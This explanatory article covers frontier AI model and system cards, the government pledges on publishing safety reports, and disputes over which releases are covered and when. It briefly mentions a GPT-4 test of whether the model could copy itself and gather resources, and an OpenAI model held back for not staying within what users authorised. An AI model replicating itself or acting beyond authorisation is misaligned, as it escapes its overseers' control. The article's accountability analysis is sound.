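# Safety reports at the launch of frontier AI models: what they should contain, when they are due, and how to judge them

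## What a model report is and who relies on it

A model report is a document in which an AI developer describes what one of its models can do, where it fails, and how the company tested it for danger. Reports range from a few pages to a few hundred. The most closely watched ones cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers usually publish a report when they launch a model. The practice began voluntarily, but developers then made pledges to governments, starting at the White House in 2023, and laws later added requirements.

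### From training to general availability

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The developer then uses human judgements of its answers to train it to be more useful and to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes both stages. It also shows that a company can hold a trained model for months before releasing it to the public. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI tested and adjusted it before its public release in March 2023.

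Part of that testing was red teaming, in which people look for flaws as an attacker would. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk and law. It also built automated tests that prompt the model and classify its answers, so that staff could compare versions. Either kind of test counts as a dangerous-capability evaluation if it checks whether the model can help with serious harm, such as making weapons or attacking computer systems.

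Staff often work with a model well before customers do. The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the use of AI systems inside the companies that develop them "internal deployment". Thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon for coding, research and writing when Google announced it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Some models are never released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An unreleased model can still matter a good deal, because developers increasingly use their best models to automate AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal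 Deployments?* that outsiders have little oversight of that use.

Developers tend to release models to the public in stages. In a preview release, anyone can use the model, but the developer labels it experimental or preliminary. At general availability, the developer declares the model a finished product. Developers choose these labels themselves and can change them. In a later edition of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google changed one version's label from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)" and gave the "Preview" label to a newer version. Gemini 2.0 Pro never left the experimental stage, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no card for it.

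Products and models do not always match one to one, either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what users can do with a dangerous capability.

### Four kinds of document

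A **model card** is a short model report, and the kind Google usually publishes. Google DeepMind describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance among the essential information a card provides. It also warns that Google may update a card from time to time, so a citation needs the date of the version as well as the name of the model.

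A **system card** is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish this form. For GPT-4, OpenAI counted use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding model from November 2025, covers both safety training, which changes the model itself, and product restrictions, such as a sealed-off workspace and limits on network access. A filter in the product can stop an answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't change what the model is able to do.

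A **technical report** resembles an academic paper, and Google explains the term that way. It covers a model's capabilities, limitations and scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The amount of safety material varies from report to report.

A **safety framework** is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike the other documents, it is not about a particular model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. In the OpenAI framework that METR surveyed, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to a novice (someone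 with only a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

The framework sets the rule in advance. The developer then tests a new model against that rule and publishes the outcome in the model report. A score on a biology test means little to a reader who does not know what score would have changed the company's plans.

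A document's title is not a reliable guide to what it contains. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, notes that Google DeepMind's "model cards" often contain the kind of safety and deployment information that other companies put in a system card. A launch post is different from both. OpenAI uses *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* to advertise benchmark gains and lower prices, and puts the framework assessment in a separate system card.

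### The documents at one launch

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, as "rolling out soon". Members of Google's Fairwind Program, which serves governments and trusted partners, got access first, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reported that trusted cybersecurity specialists and Google's own teams were to get Argon without the usual restrictions on its cyber capabilities. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, in a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*.

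Gemini 4 Argon has two model reports, a model card and a longer safety report. Google DeepMind's list dates the model card 13 October, but the list shows only the latest update, so the card may have first appeared earlier. The safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is dated October. In the review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) gives the card's length as 14 pages and the safety report's as 217.

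In the long report, Google first sets out its safeguards and then goes through the risk areas of its Frontier Safety Framework. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons starts with threat modelling (working out how someone might use the model to do harm), followed by an assessment against the framework's thresholds, external testing and a conclusion. In a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it could not rule out that Argon without mitigations was approaching several thresholds, including one for help with high-impact cyberattacks and another for biological information. Google added safeguards in response. Readers who want the exact thresholds also have to consult the framework.

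OpenAI presents similar material in a different format. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a set of web pages with a PDF attached. It has sections on internal deployment, the framework assessment and safeguards, along with a change log.

### From a two-page card to the system card

The original idea was much smaller. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, and people usually date the model card from that year.

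Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no way to learn this beforehand. Worried about such bias, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results by group and by combinations such as age and sex. They also wanted developers to describe the model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, choice of metrics, data and any caveats. They wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. They accepted that details of training data might be impossible to provide, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

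The cards became popular among people who share models online. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed some 32,000 of them and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

Meta introduced public system cards in 2022, and an early example covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. According to Samadi, the reasoning was that such a product contains many models, along with ranking procedures and policy decisions, so a card about one model would miss most of it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes system cards in this older sense, as accounts of how a whole AI system performs a specific task.

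A buyer could use an older model card to check whether a smile detector suited the job. The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023 was closer to a public case for releasing a model that the company itself had found to be risky. OpenAI (2023) printed it inside the model's technical report, after the appendix, and credited both model cards and system cards as its inspiration. The card ran to about 60 pages and covered twelve areas of risk, from false statements to weapons proliferation. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive" and its printed examples "cherry picked".

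### Who uses the reports

Outside researchers read model reports to decide whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. In his review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. He rejected the company's conclusion that the model had not reached a threshold for AI autonomy either, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He could dispute that conclusion only because Anthropic had published it.

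Mitchell and colleagues foresaw a modest use for governments, helping officials know what to ask about a model. The stakes are higher with frontier models, because an official may now have to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate or whether to demand more. Charnock and colleagues designed their list of disclosures about internal deployment for both public system cards and the private periodic reports that new regulation requires.

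Business customers can use a model report to choose a model and decide how far to trust it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, includes two results that a firm would want to know before running the model on its own systems. The model was tested as an agent acting on a computer, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

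Journalists use the reports to check what a company says about itself, and they notice when a report is missing. When Fortune (2025) asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the model had been through pre-release testing and that more safety information was "forthcoming", but Fortune had no results to check the testing claim against.

Rival developers also read model reports. They can compare the results with their own, as Mitchell and colleagues expected, and see how much testing a competitor thinks is enough. Google used the Argon safety report to urge the rest of the industry to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection.

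### What only the developer holds

All of these readers depend on the company whose model they are judging, most obviously because nobody else has the model before release unless the company grants access. An outsider who wants to test it independently can't start until launch day, when the company has already decided to release it.

The public version also comes with its safeguards on. Suppose a researcher asks a new model for help with a pathogen and it refuses. The refusal is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the model could have helped. To find out, someone has to test a version without the safeguards. OpenAI used "GPT-4-early" to show the risks of GPT-4 with minimal mitigations. Anthropic used a simulated covert influence campaign to test a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. Ordinary customers cannot get such versions.

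The developer also withholds the test questions, the model's full answers, and the runs left out of the report. There can be decent reasons for this, since publishing good questions about weapons might help someone build one. But it leaves readers with numbers they cannot interpret. Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the Argon report but complained that he often could not tell what its scores meant, and that Google switched between two older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead.

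External evaluators, meaning bodies outside the company that test the model or review its tests, narrow the gap, but on the developer's terms. For Mythos 5.2, METR received an early version of the underlying model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Outsiders know about this difference only because someone disclosed it. Samadi writes that system cards in general support scrutiny but remain under the control of the organisations whose systems they describe.

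A person judging a model report therefore has to work through these questions, in this order, because there is no sense in calling a report late or thin before knowing what the company owed:

1. What did the developer promise to publish?
2. Does the promise cover this release, given that the developer itself decides what to call a preview and what to call a finished product?
3. When was the report due?
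4. What did it have to contain?
5. Can anyone outside the company check its claims?

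## What the companies promised to publish

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House they would publish a report on each significant new model. No later pledge to a government describes in as much detail what a report should contain. The G7 governments used much of the same wording in their code of conduct that October, and sixteen companies repeated part of it in Seoul in May 2024. All of these pledges are voluntary.

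### Commitment six

The promise is the sixth of eight in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Those reports "should include":

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities
- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for
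- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial testing (red teaming) that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy

The companies "commit" to publishing reports, but they list only what the reports "should" contain. A reader therefore has a stronger case for complaining that a report is missing than that it has too little about bias. The last item on the list also has some bearing on timing, because if a company tests a model to decide whether to deploy it, the results exist by launch day.

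The one exception is that companies need to publish dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A company could reasonably rely on this to withhold the questions from a bioweapons test, or even some of the results. It would be much harder to justify withholding findings on bias this way, and harder still to justify publishing nothing. Commitment six has no exception for trade secrets.

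Commitment one adds something that readers can easily miss, because it comes under the heading of testing. There the companies commit to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures in their transparency reports", meaning the reports described in commitment six. So a report should explain how the company tested the model as well as what it found. The companies also agreed to give significant attention to five subjects when they design their red teaming:

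- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as discrimination

They promised to draw on independent experts for this work. They did not promise to let those experts publish their own findings.

In its introduction to the July document, the White House went further, writing that companies must establish that a product is safe before the public can use it, and that this involves testing it and "making the results of those assessments public". Read alone, the passage comes close to a promise to publish before release. It is good evidence of what the White House wanted, but weak evidence that the companies accepted a deadline, because the introduction is in the administration's voice and the list of commitments follows under a separate heading. OpenAI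 left out the introduction when it posted the list on its own website.

The pledge has no end date. The companies "intend" it to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and whether newer AI laws meet that description is debatable. Nothing in the document ties the pledge to President Biden's time in office, so the change of president in January 2025 did not end it.

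### Three rounds of signatures and two definitions of scope

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI was not in any of the three groups.

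The July and September signatories accepted slightly different promises. In July, the commitments about particular models applied only to generative models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same commitment six but covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

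Suppose Cohere releases its best model so far, and it is still weaker than OpenAI's best. Cohere would have to publish a report under the September definition but not under the July one, which covers only models that advance the industry frontier. The definition probably changed because few of the September companies were ever going to release the most powerful model in the world, so they would have had to publish almost nothing under the July definition.

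The narrower definition therefore applies to the companies with the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed in July. If one of them releases its best model shortly after a rival releases a better one, a literal reader could say the weaker model is out of scope.

The September definition has a different gap. It compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", released or not, while the July examples are of models already released. A September signatory could therefore keep its strongest model in-house, release a weaker one, and argue that it did not have to publish a report.

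Neither document explains how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, or who decides. Neither includes a list of signatories, so the two texts don't show which definition Apple accepted.

### The G7 code of conduct

The leaders of the G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the AI policy research group CAIDP. The code, titled *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, has eleven actions. Under the third, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems".

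The G7's suggested contents closely follow commitment six: details of the evaluations, the system's capacities and limitations, a discussion of its effects and risks, and the results of red teaming. The G7 added human rights risks to the subjects evaluations should cover. But it introduced the whole list with "for example", so the contents are looser than in the White House version.

The G7 also went further by asking developers to keep their reports up to date and to write them clearly enough for users and for businesses that deploy the system. The third action contains no exception for dangerous information, but the G7 asked developers to apply the whole code in proportion to the risks, which leaves them some discretion.

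The code is voluntary guidance that organisations "may endorse". It sets out what seven governments wanted, and becomes a company's own promise only if the company adopts it.

Unlike the 2023 White House pledges, the code has a follow-up scheme. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, helped the G7 create a voluntary reporting framework, which it describes as a "monitoring mechanism" for the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme began in February 2025 and its first round produced 25 reports. CAIDP's list of organisations whose reports came out on 22 April 2025 includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several Japanese telecoms companies and a preparatory school.

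Each organisation describes its own practices for managing risk. These descriptions may help readers compare how Google and OpenAI say they work in general, but readers can't use them to tell whether either company published an adequate report on a particular model, or when.

### The Seoul commitments

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the next pledge at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), another archived copy, lists sixteen signatories. They include all seven companies from the first White House round, and Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven are G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had more signatories by 7 February 2025.

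The companies' main promise in Seoul was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. That deadline does not cover reports on individual models.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning the six earlier paragraphs. Those include promises to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to check whether it has crossed a threshold, and to hold it back if the company cannot reduce the risks enough. Whether this requires companies to publish a report on every model is debatable.

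Paragraph VII also has wider exceptions than commitment six. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". The company has to weigh its own commercial interest against the public's, and the signatories named nobody to review its decision.

Companies are supposed to give governments some of the information they withhold from the public. They "should still share more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly with trusted actors". Those actors include each company's home government, meaning that of the country where it is headquartered (the United States for OpenAI, France for Mistral), or a body that government appoints. The sentence ends with "as appropriate", so companies keep some say over what they share.

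The promises about external evaluators are weaker. Under paragraph I, companies should consider results from "independent third-party evaluators" and governments when they assess risks, again "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, they must explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and whether they follow it. A company could keep that promise by stating that no outsider helped. That would still be useful, because readers would know that the company had checked its own work.

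The opening paragraphs contain a more direct promise about model reports. The signatories "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", and the list that follows closely matches the eight White House commitments. One item is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This repeats most of the heading of White House commitment six, but omits the four required contents and the heading's reference to societal risks. For xAI and Mistral, which had not signed the White House commitments, it is the clearest promise of model reports in any of these pledges.

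The Seoul definition of scope is also broader than the one from July 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so it would include a new Google model that only equalled OpenAI's best.

### The companies' own policies

The Seoul signatories left the details to each company's framework, and some companies made promises about launches in theirs. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would release its test results for major deployments. It promised to cover the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. For a model above the "High" threshold, it would also describe the safeguards. OpenAI reserved the right to redact or summarise this material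 for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to release summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards when it deployed a model. OpenAI's promise had no comparable wording about timing.

These promises fill some gaps in the government pledges. For example, OpenAI promised to publish its reasons for deploying a model, which readers need to judge the decision and which are not among the four contents of commitment six. But a company can rewrite its own policy at any time, so anyone holding it to one of these promises needs the version that was in force on launch day.

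### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Both companies had joined the first round of White House commitments in 2023.

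The Accord is one page long and has four layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each of them at length:

- A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
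- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers includes a promise to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those standards might one day cover publication, but the Accord does not commit the companies to that.

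Critics have also questioned how firm the promises are. One, who had negotiated binding agreements with companies at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment, judged the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). The critic also objected to the phrase "we believe each company should implement", saying that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should". That objection is a little too strong, because the signatories declare in a later sentence, quoted by The Western Journal, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the government cannot enforce that sentence either. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Accord carries no legal weight, although Trump called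 it "morally binding".

The most substantial promise, to use an outside auditor, was not entirely new. Eastland notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to having independent evaluators. The signatories also did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped to design the controls under review, or might agree to leave major risks out of the assessment. The gap is real, though Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Such problems are also harder for outsiders to notice when the auditor's report stays with the board.

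Trump had taken a different approach in June 2026, when he ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Officials might see a model early under this arrangement, but the public would not get a report from it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats the Accord as a move towards lighter regulation.

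The Accord does not replace the promises of 2023. It cannot meet the condition the companies set for ending those promises, because it is not a regulation and its four layers do not cover public reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the 2023 promises.

### The pledges side by side

A dash in this table marks something that the pledge does not specify.

| Pledge | Who signed | Models covered | What must be public | By when | Who checks |
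|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Generative models more powerful than the industry frontier | A report with the four contents of commitment six, plus red-teaming and safety procedures | — | — |
| White House, September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Generative models more powerful than the company's own best | The same | — | — |
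| White House, July 2024 | Apple | Unclear which of the two definitions applies | The same | — | — |
| G7 code, October 2023 | No signatories; organisations may endorse it | The most advanced AI systems | A transparency report on each significant new release, kept up to date | — | Voluntary self-reports through the OECD, on general practices only |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, more by February 2025 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | A safety framework, how the company carries it out, and models' capabilities and limitations | Framework: before the summit in France. Model reports: — | — |
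| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Frontier models that a company trains and deploys | — | — | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |

No row in the table gives a deadline for a model report, and the column for who checks is nearly empty. The White House commitments of 2023 have the fullest list of contents but assign nobody to check them. The Accord has three layers of checking, but they apply to a company's internal controls, and the public has no right to see the results.

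## Which releases are covered, and when the report is due

A developer accused of withholding a report can argue that its promise never covered the release, or that the report is not due yet. Whether either defence holds depends mainly on commitment six of July 2023, in which the companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". In a few cases, the Seoul commitments change whether these defences hold.

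### What the wording leaves out

"Public release" is the easiest term to apply. It excludes models that a company uses only internally or gives only to chosen customers. In 2026, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 for partners that the US government had vetted, then opened it to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Only the second step was a public release. A release is still public if the company charges for access, since anyone who pays can use the model.

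"Significant" is vaguer, because the companies did not define it and it could describe either the model or the release. If a developer offers its best model to only two hundred volunteers, the model is significant but the release may not be. Commitment one, on red teaming, covers "major public releases of new models", where "major" plainly describes the release. If the drafters meant the same thing both times, the number of people who get access matters. On either interpretation, a developer could use the word to exclude small changes, but hardly its best model once anyone can use it.

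The requirement that a model be "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" excludes far more. "Current" could refer to the day of the pledge or the day of the release. The White House gave the leading models of July 2023, such as GPT-4, as examples. If the frontier were fixed at their level, the pledge would cover almost every important model since, and many small ones. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, took the pledge to cover major releases that beat the state of the art when they came out. That is the more natural interpretation, because an industry's frontier moves. It is also more lenient to developers, since any model that meets this test would also meet the fixed one.

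"Overall" means that a model need not win every test. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet beating the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 70.3% to 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. By May, the same card also showed OpenAI's newer o3 ahead on several tests. The comparison therefore needs a fixed date. The day the public first got access is the sensible choice, because a developer could otherwise wait for a rival to overtake its model and then claim that its own model was out of scope.

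Nobody is responsible for deciding which model is more powerful, so a company's own advertising is often the best evidence. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced Gemini 2.5 as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks" and first by a significant margin on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded from the benchmark claim that the model was clearly in scope. Nolan and Kahn were slightly more cautious and wrote "almost certainly". A developer can still argue that benchmarks exaggerate its model's abilities, but the argument is awkward if it has just used those benchmarks to promote the model.

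### "The model is experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, explained that the company uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Google would then publish a model card at the production launch, describing safety tests it had already run, according to TIME.

This argument has some merit. A report on a version that will change in three weeks will soon be out of date, and a small trial may not be a "significant" release. A developer could also argue that "deployment", the word the companies used when they described adversarial testing, means the launch of a finished product.

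But the companies promised reports on public releases and made no exception for unfinished products. Google itself called the release a "public preview" when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to more developers. Doshi's explanation also depends on the release being limited, but TIME points out that days before she gave it, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

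The activist group PauseAI UK objected to the label in an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 63 parliamentarians from across the UK. The signatories argued that a frontier system anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense", and asked Google DeepMind to define deployment by public access. One of them, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME to imagine a carmaker asking the public for feedback on when the brakes don't work.

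The label can also change while the model stays the same. Google said its June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro would become the generally available version a couple of weeks later. When Google made that release, 9to5Google reported "no changes" from the preview. The model could therefore help a malicious user just as much during the preview as after it.

Calling a model "experimental" is a good reason not to publish a safety report during a closed trial with a limited number of testers, but a poor one once anyone can sign up, and a worse one if the developer is advertising the model as the best in the world.

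### "The model is not at the frontier"

This defence has the best support in the text, because a July signatory that releases a weaker model has no obligations under commitment six. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. The company called it "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks.

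A company that also signed in Seoul has a weaker defence when it points to its own stronger model. A model only has to "match" the most advanced ones to fall within the Seoul definition, so the company's weaker model is still covered if it equals the best that rivals offer.

Small, cheap models make it harder to decide which releases are covered. Shao (2026) reported Google's claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the smallest and cheapest line in the family, equalled larger rival models on some benchmarks. Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship Pro model. A model can equal larger ones on some tests without being more powerful overall, so Google could probably have left Flash out under the July definition. Google published a card anyway, which Google DeepMind dates 2 September 2026, the day of the launch.

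Overall power is also an imperfect test of danger, because a model could trail its rivals in most subjects and still be the best at finding flaws in software. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as substantially better than GPT-4o at building websites but published no safety report, so outsiders could not tell whether the new model had also become better at anything dangerous. It is fair to criticize the definition the companies agreed to in 2023 for this weakness, but the weakness doesn't show that a company broke its promise by relying on that definition.

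### "It is a product built on a model already reported"

The scope clause is about models, and the companies promised reports on new ones. If a developer puts an unchanged chatbot model into an email program, and the program only gives people another place to use it, the existing report covers that release, and a second report would add almost nothing.

The situation is different if the product lets the model do more. The heading of commitment six covers "model or system capabilities", and in commitment one the companies agreed to consider the effects of tool use. A model that can only write text might draft a fraudulent message, but with a browser and an email account it might also find the victims and send the message. Tests of the text-only version would not show how often the version with these tools refuses, or how much of the fraud it can carry out.

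Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Developers often train a model further on narrower material to make it better at coding or security work. Google said in April 2025 that it would publish its more complete report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that this might leave fine-tuned versions without separate results. He warned that they can behave very differently from the original model, Kahn and Nolan reported.

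Developers have sometimes published separate reports on such products. OpenAI published one for its deep research tool 22 days after release, and Google DeepMind lists separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. These examples are good evidence that reporting on a product is useful and practical, though they don't prove that the 2023 promise required a report each time.

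The defence therefore holds for a new interface, but not if extra training, tools or computing power have changed what the system can do and it is still powerful enough to be in scope.

### "It is only a minor update"

It would be unreasonable to expect a new safety report for every adjustment to a model. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. A developer can reasonably cite the words "new" and "significant" as grounds for not reporting on a change like that.

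Google has a more technical argument for not repeating every test after an update. It sets an internal alarm well below each capability threshold in its safety framework, which it calls a critical capability level. If a model does not trigger the alarm, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will not reach the threshold. It tests on a regular schedule and after an exceptional jump in ability.

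For example, according to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the March version reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but for no other risk. When Google updated the model in May, it reran some of the cyber tests and no other dangerous-capability tests. The new version solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the main cyber set, and the old one solved 21. That result is reassuring about cyberattacks, but for the other risks, readers have to accept Google's assumption that the update was too small to matter.

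The assumption gets weaker as updates accumulate. Shao counted four Gemini Flash models in 106 days. Even if each was a minor improvement on the one before, the fourth was very different from the first. A reader should compare an update with the last version for which the developer published full results. Otherwise a company could go from a weak model to a dangerous one in small steps without having to report on any of them.

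Retraining and higher scores in areas related to the framework's risks are better evidence that an update is major than its version number, which the developer chooses. Outsiders can see only some of this evidence, so a developer that claims an update is minor should at least publish the comparison behind that claim.

### Three readings of the deadline

If the promise covers a release, commitment six still doesn't give a date for the report. Readers have interpreted this omission in three ways.

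**The report is due when the public can first use the model.** This reading fits the word "release", the opening of the White House document, and a sentence in commitment six where the companies "acknowledge that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. People start using a model on the first day, so they need the information then. The weakness of this reading is that the companies promised to publish reports "for" their releases, not "with" or "before" them.

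**General availability.** The report is due when the developer declares the model finished. Doshi's account of experimental releases implies something like this for model cards, and Google planned to publish its longer technical report on the 2.5 series after general availability. A report written at this point has the advantage of describing the version that businesses will rely on for years. But the phrase "general availability" isn't in the pledge. Google used it for a stable version ready for "enterprise-scale applications", a commercial standard with no direct connection to danger. The developer also controls the date. Gemini 2.0 Pro never got past the experimental stage, so on this reading Google never had to publish a report on it.

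**A reasonable time.** The developer has to publish reasonably soon after release, but there is no fixed deadline. Courts often read a term like this into contracts that have no date. The pledge isn't a contract, but the same approach suits it because this approach adds the least to what the companies wrote. The difficulty is deciding what is reasonable. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash after 20 days, so even a report published three weeks after 3.7 Flash's release would have come out after the next model.

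### Whether a late report breaks the promise

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not necessarily break a commitment. Google had promised at the White House to publish reports on its significant releases, and in Seoul to report its models' capabilities publicly, but it had not promised to do either at the time of public deployment. He also thought public deployment was a bad time to focus on, because most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models.

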